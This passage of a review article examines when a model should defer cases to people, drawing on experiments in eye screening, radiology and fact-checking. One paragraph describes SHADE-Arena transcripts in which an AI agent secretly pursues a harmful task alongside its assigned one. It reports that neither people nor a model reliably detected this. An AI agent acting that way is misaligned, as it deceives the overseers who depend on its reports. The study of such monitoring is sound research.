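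Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Clinicians might resent or ignore a model that lay people would follow, but that would not obviously make them treat less. Sensing that a case is difficult also does not seem to be enough to improve people's decisions. Clinicians rated patients as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without a model), but their accuracy did not rise above its original level.

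This is mildly reassuring for routing designs. They usually pass on the whole case, as the Serengeti system does, so the person sees no scores that could distract from the deferred question. The clinic would have the same problem as the clinicians if its model decided some diseases in a photograph and left others to the grader. Hiding all the scores would then be safer, or the clinic could at least test whether graders overlook the diseases left to them.

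### When most deferred cases have the same answer

Neither experiment varied the mix of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, did so after first measuring how much deferral rules distort it. They tried a plain confidence threshold, a rule that compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's, and the surrogate loss from *Who Should Predict?*

In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, it made up about 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays. It would then be roughly four or five times as common as before among the X-rays a radiologist read.

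The distortion was greater when the researchers made one class rarer in the training data. With a set of galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules and to 67% under the third. Something similar could happen in a clinic if a disease is common among its patients but rare in its model's training data.

The researchers then tested how such a mix affects people. They analysed the answers of 226 online participants, who each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from a pool that a deferral rule had passed on. For one group, half of the galaxies were smooth. For the other two groups, 90% were of one kind. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

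| Galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others. People did worse on whichever kind made up most of their images. When the two kinds are weighted equally, each group's accuracy is between 72% and 75%, and there was no significant general effect of the mix. Overall accuracy still fell by 9 or 10 points in the lopsided groups, because nine tenths of their images were the kind they had become worse at.

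Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix. They compare this with the test-taker's effect, in which students who have answered "B" several times in a row start to doubt the next "B". The figures fit this account. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, people called only about 57% of the images smooth. They would have called about 67% smooth if they had judged each kind of galaxy as accurately as the balanced group did.

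The researchers also examined people's switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers, but this was not true in the balanced group. The researchers had not planned this analysis around a firm prediction and do not consider it conclusive.

Other research has found the opposite bias. People tend to miss what they are searching for, such as a weapon in luggage or a cancer in a mammogram, more often when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found it among trained airport screeners and in real breast screening, but their own participants did better on the rare kind of galaxy.

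If the prevalence effect dominates, deferral could make radiologists better at finding collapsed lungs, because the condition would be less rare in the images they read. Estimates based on stored decisions would then understate the team's ability to find it. If people instead expect an even mix, their accuracy is most at risk when almost all deferred cases have the same answer. Radiologists know from experience that most X-rays show no collapsed lung, whereas the galaxy participants lacked such experience and received no feedback. The prevalence effect therefore seems the better guide for medical screening, but none of these experiments tested radiologists on deferred cases.

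A 10-point fall in human accuracy is enough to cancel the clinic's gain from deferral. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which takes almost no effort, and making the deferral rule account for how the mix of cases affects people's accuracy.

Their experiment varied the proportions of the two answers but did not compare hard cases with ordinary ones. On that question, they cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people worked either on items that a model had deferred or on items drawn at random. Those given the deferred items felt more capable and more satisfied with the task. This suggests that working on deferred cases need not discourage people, at least in a short session without the fatigue of a full working day.

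### Choosing the message along with the deferral rule

If a message changes how people decide, a designer can choose it as they would a threshold. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory. It calls people impressionable when their answers depend on how a system presents the model's output. For each case, the designer chooses whether to defer, what to show the person and how to combine the person's answer with the model's. As in the earlier comparison rule, the best option has the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and the person's time. But the person's probability of being right now depends on the message, which can change which cases are worth deferring. On the Serengeti system's deferred images, participants without a message would be about 2 points more accurate than the model. If the deferral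 message adds 3.5 points, their advantage becomes about 5.5 points. If a person's time on one image counts as much as 0.03 errors, deferral is then worthwhile only with the message.

Gao and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Collect records of cases in which the system tried different messages, including cases that it did not defer.
2. Fit a model that predicts the final answer and the truth for each combination of case, message and deferral decision.
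3. Check the predicted costs against the records and correct the model wherever they disagree by more than a set tolerance.
4. For each new case, choose the option with the lowest predicted cost.

If graders become busier and their time costs more, the designer repeats only the last step. The paper proves that the resulting policy comes close to the best one in a chosen family, but the proof requires records in which every option had at least some minimum chance of being tried on every kind of case. A hospital that has always shown its staff the same message therefore has no suitable records. Under the paper's bound, halving the minimum chance quadruples the number of records needed.

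The paper's main test uses a simulator fitted to more than 30,000 recorded interactions, in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The paper contains no new experiment with people. The message was the AI's displayed confidence, which the system could raise or lower. Adjusting it improved the simulated people's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on questions about art and from 72.2% to 73.3% on detecting sarcasm. On art, the AI alone was as accurate as the simulated people with the adjusted advice.

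Choosing case by case did better on sarcasm, where the best version reached 80.6% while consulting people again on only 9.9% of cases. However, the system already knew each person's first answer and confidence, which a routing design would not know, and the researchers counted only the further consultation as human effort.

A second test used the recorded judgements of 159 radiologists on 324 chest X-rays. It compared the AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with the AI's help, but did not test a deferral message. The third test used another simulator, for house prices. The paper therefore gives designers a way to use evidence about messages, and in its simulations, adjusting the message alone improved results by about 1 point. It has no direct evidence on whether people who know that a model has deferred decide as they did before.

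### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments compares people's decisions on the same cases before and after a deferral rule goes into use and the model starts deciding the other cases. The clinic could make this comparison by randomly assigning graders to four groups and measuring their accuracy on the 200 deferred photographs.

| | Grade all 1,000 photographs | Grade only the 200 deferred photographs |
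|---|---|---|
| No message | Conditions behind stored decisions | Effect of the different mix |
| Deferred photographs carry a message | Effect of the message | Conditions in a routing design |

To estimate the error in a retrospective simulation, the clinic multiplies the difference in accuracy between the top left and bottom right groups by the deferral rate. The other two groups help identify the cause. If accuracy falls even without the message, the clinic should look at the mix of cases. If it falls only with the message, better wording or training may restore it.

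The clinic should use the photographs that its actual deferral rule selects, without balancing them or choosing them by the right answer. It should count missed disease and false alarms separately, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments even though their accuracy fell only slightly and not significantly. Graders should also work for several weeks with the feedback they would normally get, to give them time to learn what kinds of photograph the model defers. If the model scores several diseases, the clinic needs another group for which it hides all the scores, not only the unreliable ones.

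A large screening programme could run such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 1,250 independent decisions. Seven graders judging 200 deferred photographs each would provide that many decisions. In practice, the trial would need more decisions than this, because one grader's decisions resemble each other and several graders would judge the same photographs.

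## Whether showing the model's answer adds to splitting the cases

A clinic that defers 200 photographs to its grader still has the model's output for each one, and showing it takes almost no extra work. On the Serengeti images, showing a yes-or-no prediction made people less accurate. A probability might work better, because people can also use it to judge how much to rely on the prediction. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared routing designs that showed people the model's probability with designs that didn't.

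### One curve for choosing among designs

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, they earned 35 cents for each right answer, and they saw the right answer after each statement. Of the roughly 42,000 statements in the pool, 65.4% were true. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, which had no internet access. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" and adjusted them to match how often such statements were true.

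Let x be this calibrated probability that a statement is true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. A model that decides alone answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Comparing the two settles who should decide:

automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise defer it

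By the copying argument, V(x) could never fall below max(x, 1 − x) for a person who weighed the evidence correctly. Wherever V(x) is lower, people lose accuracy because they rely too little on the model.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each, or 45,030 in total, and always saw x. They were right 73.5% of the time and the model was right 73.3% of the time, but they were right on different statements.

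| Model's probability that the statement is true | Model alone | People who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

The model alone was more accurate than people when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values, people were more accurate, by up to 12 percentage points where the model was most uncertain.

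Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to predict the accuracy of designs they had not yet tried. This assumes that a message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it implies. A person who learns only that 57% of the deferred statements are true should then be as accurate as one who sees x = 0.57 for a single statement. The assumption fails if, for example, people and the model find the same statements hard, because a group of statements with an average of 0.57 may include some that are easy for both.

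Under this assumption, the best routing design with advice defers statements with x between 0.33 and 0.69 and shows x to the person. The best design without advice defers a narrower range, from 0.40 to 0.67, and tells people only that 57% of these statements are true. This second design automates more because people who don't see x are less accurate on statements near the ends of the range.

### Predictions and results

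In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs. For the two routing designs, participants judged only the deferred statements, and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy on the rest from its calibrated probabilities. The last column gives the average human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
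|---|---|---|---|
| Routing with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Routing without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| Advice on every case | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| Three-level advice on every case | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| Model alone | 73.3% | not tested separately | 0 |
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

Splitting the cases improved accuracy. Routing with advice was 2.6 points more accurate than advice on every case and 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone, and both differences were statistically significant. It was also 6 points more accurate than people alone, so it outperformed both people and the model, which is called complementarity.

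Adding advice to routing made no significant difference (0.2 points, p = 0.44), and a true gain of more than about 1 point is unlikely given these figures. Routing without advice also took a fifth less human time because it deferred fewer statements.

If people have to decide every case, giving them advice is useful. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points over no advice, and a three-level signal did as well as the exact probability. But people who got advice on every statement were no more accurate than the model alone, and they spent about 45 seconds on each statement.

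The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results for all five designs, but an error of 1.6 points is as large as the gain from routing over the model alone. People alone did better than predicted, probably because the statements that the model was sure about were also slightly easier for people. Advice on every case did worse in the second stage than in the first, when participants had fewer statements to judge and took longer over each. Neither error affects the main comparison, which is between two measured results. A more serious limitation is that the two routing designs deferred different ranges of statements, so the 0.2-point difference between them combines the effect of advice with the effect of a wider range.

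### Why the advice added so little

One possible reason is that people ignored useful advice on the deferred statements. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical rule that best combined each participant's reported probability with the model's. The rule reached 75.3%, hardly more than the 74.9% from routing with advice. It was about as accurate as the people in the range where people should decide, and about as accurate as the model in the range where the model should.

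So the participants wasted little information on the deferred statements. A model probability near 0.5 is of little help in judging a statement, however well people use it. Probabilities near the ends of the deferred range, at 0.35 or 0.65, are more informative, but there the model is almost as accurate as the person receiving the advice, so the designer can automate those cases instead. The design without advice does this, which explains how it can omit the advice with little loss of accuracy.

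The check is limited because participants saw the model's probabilities and then summed up whatever they had found in a single number, their own probability. If people and the model exchanged reasons, they might decide the same cases more accurately.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People's misuse of advice matters mainly on the cases where the model is confident, which is why automating those cases works better than giving people advice on them. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

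A simple model of how people combine evidence uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false":

log odds of the person's answer = a × log odds from the model + b × log odds from the person's own evidence

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that their participants gave the model's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Both weights should be 1 if true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are unrelated.

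Suppose the model puts the probability of "true" at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the person's own search suggests odds of 4 to 1 that the statement is false. With the correct weights, the combined odds are 9 to 4, so the statement has a 69% chance of being true. If the person instead gives the model's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, they put the probability at about 39% and answer "false". They overrule the model despite giving it nearly the correct weight, because they give their own evidence too much.

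The researchers estimated that people who saw advice on every case would be 1.7 points more accurate if their overconfidence were corrected. Correcting these people's slight neglect of the model would add only 0.1 points, and perfect use of both sources would add 2.2. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it treats everything a participant knows about a statement as a single signal. The division between the two causes is therefore less certain than the finding that people under-used the advice.

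Participants also worked less when the model's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. In the second stage, they used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the model's probability and for 69% when they did not.

The researchers estimate that this reduction in effort lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the model gave less than a 25% chance of being true. When the model's probability was between 25% and 75%, people spent about 1 second less on each statement, but their own evidence was no less accurate. Reduced effort therefore mostly harms accuracy on cases that a routing design would automate anyway.

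A designer who has to keep a person on every case might try to offset the under-use by exaggerating the model's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best exaggeration for people who take the display at face value. It would show 100% whenever the model's real probability was at least 75% and 0% whenever it was at most 32%, and accuracy would be 74.7%. Once people learned what the displayed numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from showing the true probabilities, because the exaggerated display gives them less information.

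### Radiologists with a model's probabilities

The fact-checkers were amateurs, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, latest revision November 2025) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw a model's probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. This gave four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both.

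Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the model's probabilities and then with them. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed when the model's probability was visible.

The 2019 model, CheXpert, used only the image. The researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. Their main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, which can be a sign of fluid or infection in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

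The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. A rule that combined the model's probability with a radiologist's unaided judgement reached 0.88, but radiologists who saw the model's probabilities did not achieve that gain themselves. Their own probabilities moved towards the model's, and the average gap shrank by 18%, yet their average error did not fall significantly and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced the average error by a small but significant 4%.

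Advice had almost no effect on average because it helped on some cases and hurt on others. Radiologists did better with the model's probability when it was close to zero, meaning the model was confident the finding was absent, and worse when it was in the middle of the scale. Advice was therefore harmful on the cases most like those a confidence threshold would defer, whereas in the fact-checking experiment it made little difference.

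#### How an extra piece of evidence can do harm

Agarwal and colleagues used the repeated readings to estimate the same two weights as in the fact-checking study. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.87, which is nearly right, and the model's probability a weight of 0.26, which is far too low.

If radiologists give their own evidence about the right weight, giving the model's advice too little weight cannot explain the harm. A radiologist with this bias adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever they change a decision, someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would have changed it too.

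The second error was to treat the model's probability as independent of what the radiologist had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a more general form of the double-counting described earlier, and it can even lead radiologists to change their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a strong sign of opacity, and the model, which usually gives such images a probability of 80%, gives this one 40%. That is lower than expected for such an image, so it is a reason for doubt. But a radiologist who compares it only with the share of all patients who have an opacity, say 20%, takes it as further support. On average, radiologists did raise their reported probabilities when the model's was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

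The researchers sorted the unaided readings by how a person who ignored this dependence would respond to the model's probability. The last column shows the actual change in average error, which is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer (0 or 1). A negative change is an improvement.

| Response if the person ignores the dependence | Share of readings | Change in error with advice |
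|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, larger than it should be | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero. The advice produced large improvements on a quarter of the readings, but smaller losses on the other three quarters offset them.

#### Human or model, but rarely both

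Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with advice would be best at each level of the model's probability. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, in line with the radiologists' own choices, and valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient.

For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, the best rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to about half, mostly without showing them the model's output. If radiologists used the output correctly, the best rule would show it to them in many more cases. The rule with the fewest costly errors would also save about $5 of radiologist time per patient compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

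This supports routing without advice, but less directly than the fact-checking result does. The researchers calculated the rule from readings of an ordinary mix of patients and did not test it on radiologists who saw only deferred cases. The rule also treats one finding at a time, although a radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for an opacity will look for other things too. The reference answers are the opinions of specialists who had no later test results to check against, but the main results held when the reference was constructed in several other ways.

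If a grader currently sees only the photograph, the effect of clinical history suggests that adding the patient's records to each deferred case may help more than adding the model's probability. The records contain information that the photograph does not.

### Two explanations for the same mistake

Both studies found that people respond too little to a model's advice, but for different reasons. The radiologists distrusted the model and judged their own reliability about right, whereas the fact-checkers gave the model nearly its proper weight and overrated themselves. In the later study, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a hypothesis, since the studies also differed in task, model and method of estimating the weights.

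The difference matters less for a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, because the answer depends on the ratio of the two weights. Their absolute size affects only how confident the person feels. The fact-checkers weighted their own evidence 2 times as heavily as the model's, and the radiologists 3.3 times. In the earlier example, where the correct answer was "true" with a probability of 69%, the radiologists' weights give 35% and the fact-checkers' give 39%, so both groups would overrule the model when they should follow it.

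The remedies differ, though. Evidence of the model's accuracy should help people who distrust the model, but would do little for people who already give it about the right weight and need to learn how often they are wrong themselves. Neither remedy is certain to work. The radiologists had already seen the model's published results and 50 example cases before they started, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. The fact-checkers were already shown the right answer after every statement.

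### The average over many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

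Comparing advice with the better of people alone and the model alone is a demanding test. In the fact-checking experiment, advice on every case raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, but this would count as a loss because they were still about 1 point less accurate than the model alone. That standard is right for a designer who is free to automate. If a person has to decide every case, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and by that measure the advice helped.

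The average is also of little use for estimating the effect of advice on deferred cases, because it summarizes results over whole sets of cases, and in both experiments by Agarwal and colleagues the effect of advice depended on the model's confidence. The studies in the meta-analysis also predate most current models, so the average is better as a summary of how people used advice in the early 2020s than as an estimate of the effect of a system a clinic would buy now.

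The reanalysis of these studies tentatively linked feedback to better results. In the fact-checking experiment, however, participants received feedback on every statement for about 45 minutes and did no better with advice than the model alone.

### Advice in daily use

Both experiments were short, and people might learn to use a model over months of work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data include 117,063 scans. The tool marks each scan as showing a clot or not, moves the positive scans to the front of the queue and highlights the suspicious region. A radiologist makes every diagnosis, so this is an advice design.

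Radiologists agreed with the tool on 97% of the scans it marked as negative and 84% of those it marked as positive. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year after its introduction and 12% by the second year, after which the rate levelled off. This decline is what one would expect if people under-use advice partly because it is unfamiliar, and it is the best reason to doubt that the experimental results describe experienced users.

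But more agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned which positive findings to trust, or may have become used to accepting them (automation bias). Whether 12% is too many rejections or too few depends on how many of the tool's positive findings were wrong, and agreement rates don't measure that. Improvements to the software over the same period could also have raised agreement.

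Radiologists differed widely and persistently. Some rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement with the tool was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who examined a moderate share of its alerts (about 26%). It was 81% among those who examined few alerts and also among those who examined nearly half. Those who examined few seem to have bypassed the tool, while those who examined nearly half seem to have checked it closely, so the same rate of agreement can have very different causes.

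Follow-up scans are a partial check on cases where a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool did not find. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed in 54% of cases that it showed no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved real clots before the second scan. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and they are unlikely to be typical.

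The hospital system's scan volume also grew by 16%, and the monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while time to diagnosis and patient mortality stayed about the same. These are comparisons over time without a control group, and the researchers leave estimates of the tool's causal effects to later work. The tool shows radiologists only a yes or a no, so none of the results separate out the scans on which its confidence was low.

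### When advice on deferred cases should help

The fact-checking result depends on that experiment's deferral rule, which treated errors in either direction as equally bad and did not count human time. The rule therefore deferred only statements with a probability fairly close to one half. Showing the model's answer is more promising where the model's predictions still differ across the deferred cases.

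This situation can arise when some errors are more harmful than others. In the earlier screening example, the model deferred every photograph with a probability of disease between 0.02 and 0.9. The grader therefore receives some photographs that are almost certainly healthy according to the model and others that are probably diseased. Hiding the probability withholds this information from the grader. The radiology results suggest caution about showing probabilities in the middle of the range, so a clinic could show only the low and high ones.

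A comparison rule can also defer cases that the model usually classifies correctly, such as the photographs with laser scars, where it is right 85% of the time. If the grader's errors and the model's are unrelated, the model's answer is useful on the few scarred photographs where the grader is unsure. On the other scarred photographs, it should rarely change the grader's mind, and a grader who gave it too much weight would become less accurate.

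With more than two possible answers, a model can be too uncertain to decide and still rule out most of the alternatives. A model that gives two eye diseases 45% each has narrowed ten candidates to two likely ones. In a yes-or-no task, an even split rules out neither answer, so it doesn't help the grader choose.

Advice may also help if it gives the grader new information, such as a change from last year's photograph, because there is then less shared evidence to count twice.

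Sometimes it is enough to tell people one number about the whole group of deferred cases. Agarwal and colleagues considered a fact-checking design in which the model may only confirm statements as true, so the statements left to people include more false ones than usual. In stored decisions, people who did not know this were 61.2% accurate on these statements. The V(x) curve predicts 65.3% accuracy for people who know the new share of true statements. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this design, but telling graders what share of deferred photographs show disease is easy and carries little risk of double-counting.

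#### What would show it

A clinic can first use stored data to estimate whether showing graders the model's probability would help. For each case it would defer, it needs the grader's unaided answer and stated confidence, the model's probability and the right diagnosis. It then fits a statistical rule that predicts the diagnosis from the first three and tests the rule on cases held back from the fitting. If the rule is no more accurate than the grader, showing the probability is unlikely to help, however well the grader uses it. If the rule is more accurate, the difference is a rough estimate of what a grader could gain by using the probability well.

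Measuring how much of that gain graders would achieve requires an experiment. The clinic would keep the deferral rule fixed and randomly decide whether to show the probability for each deferred photograph. This would remove the difference in ranges that complicates the fact-checking comparison. The clinic should break down the results by the model's probability, because an average effect near zero could again hide gains on some cases and losses on others.

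An experiment would need about 7,150 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance, as in the trial described earlier, of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 77% on deferred photographs. If 20% of photographs are deferred, that 2-point improvement would raise team accuracy by 0.4 points. A clinic whose stored data show room for no larger gain than this could reasonably leave the model's answer off the screen and skip the experiment.

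## Whether people still add accuracy to the strongest models

Routing beat GPT-4o alone in the fact-checking experiment because people were more accurate than the model on the statements it was unsure about. A stronger model is unsure less often, which may leave people with little to add. To estimate how much people would still add, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, but ran no new experiment with people.

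### A newer model with the same people

They could do this because their method describes the people by V(x), the accuracy of a person who sees the model's probability x, and the model by the share of statements at each x. A new model changes only that share. The researchers asked Sol for the probability that each of 5,000 randomly chosen statements is true, calibrated the answers, and applied the same rule, which gives each statement to whichever decider is more accurate at that x.

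| Model | Model alone | Advice on every case | Best routing with advice | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, Sol would still defer about one statement in seven, but the best team would be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone, compared with a gain of 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues calculated both gains before rounding. Dividing each gain by the share of statements deferred gives people's average advantage over the model on those statements, which is about 5 points for GPT-4o and about 3 for Sol. Most statements Sol defers have probabilities near the ends of the deferred range, where people and the model are almost equally accurate. Participants spent about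 44 seconds on each deferred statement, so each extra right answer would take about 25 minutes of human work with Sol, compared with about 15 with GPT-4o.

People who decided every case with GPT-4o's advice were 0.8 points more accurate on these statements than GPT-4o alone. With Sol's advice, they would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, so Sol is past the automation threshold for these participants.

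The small gain from routing is also hard to distinguish from zero, because the rule always takes the higher of two accuracies and so the calculation can't produce a loss.

#### The assumption about people

The estimate assumes that V(x) has not changed since 2024, when participants saw probabilities from GPT-4o. That is doubtful for the deferred statements. GPT-4o had no internet access in the experiment, so some of the statements it was unsure about were probably easy for a person to look up. If Sol has searched the web and is still unsure, a person who runs a similar search is less likely to find the answer. People's unaided judgements were also only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The correlation would probably be higher with a model that reads the same web pages. Both problems suggest that the true gain is below 0.4 points.

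The way the researchers got probabilities from Sol may also exaggerate how much people add. They had calculated GPT-4o's probabilities from the likelihood of its next word, but they asked Sol to state a number, and it often gave a rounded one. When they asked GPT-4o to state a number too, its accuracy fell to 67.5% and the gain from adding people rose to about 3 points.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the dataset's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, Sol is actually wrong on about 5% of statements, so a perfect partner could raise accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points.

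The result may understate how much accuracy people add, because the calculation sorts statements by the model's probability alone. A rule that also used the subject of a statement might find groups on which people do better than the model.

### Combining answers by confidence

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected new human answers on a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered factual knowledge, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and long reading passages. Three of the sources tested whether people can tell when an AI assistant in a transcript is behaving suspiciously. The researchers dropped one set of factual questions from the comparison because the model got 98.3% of them right.

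The 420 participants were experienced online raters but not experts in the subjects. They could use the internet and other AI tools but could not rely on AI alone. Each question received three to five human answers, and the main analysis took a majority vote of up to three. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so the study is only indirect evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Xu and colleagues had it answer each question 20 times, took its most common answer, and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. They then recalibrated both the model's confidence and the participants'.

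They then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers:

- Use the human answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold.
- Use it when the model's confidence is below one threshold and the human's is above another.
- Use it when the model's confidence is below a threshold and also no higher than the human's.
- Use whichever answer has the higher confidence, with no threshold.

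The last rule saves no human time, because a person has to answer every question before the rule can compare the person with the model. Xu and colleagues tested it only on the questions where the model was least confident. They fitted the thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest. The results come from retrospective simulations.

| | All 952 test questions | 122 questions with low model confidence |
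|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| Best threshold rule | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| Ideal rule | about 78% | 53.3% |

The ideal rule picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the 952 questions, or about 85. The best rule gained 4 of these. On the low-confidence questions, it gained 5 of a possible 19. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one on the full set, so the study cannot distinguish that gain from no gain.

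#### How much of the gap a better rule could close

Part of the gap between the best rule and the ideal one is due to luck. On yes-or-no questions, a person who guesses will be right on half of the model's errors, and no rule can predict which half.

SHADE-Arena, one of the three sets of transcripts, illustrates the problem. In some of its transcripts, an AI agent secretly carries out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. People and the model disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts, which Xu and colleagues see as a great opportunity for combining them. But the model was right on 57.8% of all the transcripts and people on 42.2%. Together with the rate of disagreement, these figures imply that people were right on only about half of the model's errors, which is about what random guessing would achieve. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every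 time would have been more accurate than either people or the model.

The model's confidence didn't help on the deception tasks either. Every confidence measure the researchers tried had an AUROC close to 0.5, no better than chance, and recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best measure reached 0.81.

The factual questions that require a search are more promising. Among the 20 on which the model was least confident, people got 9 right and the model got 6. In the 12 cases where people were right and the model was wrong, the question needed only one fact, and the model did better on questions that chain several facts. A deferral rule could therefore use the number of facts a question needs as well as the model's confidence. But Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the answers, so it needs to be tested on new questions.

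The rest of the best rule's gain came from the graduate-level science questions. The right answer to these was always the first option, which makes the gain hard to interpret, although Xu and colleagues doubt that the answer's position mattered much.

They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to help them on the low-confidence questions. The accuracy of individual participants rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On those it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not significant.

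#### A larger gain in fact verification

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combined human and AI ratings by confidence on a fact-verification task and got a better result. Xu and colleagues, who share a lead researcher with that study, report that the AI alone was 87.7% accurate, people alone 80.6% and the combination 89.3%. The 1.6-point gain removed about 13% of the AI's errors, compared with about 1% in the newer study. The DeepMind study also found that simply showing people the model's output was often ineffective.

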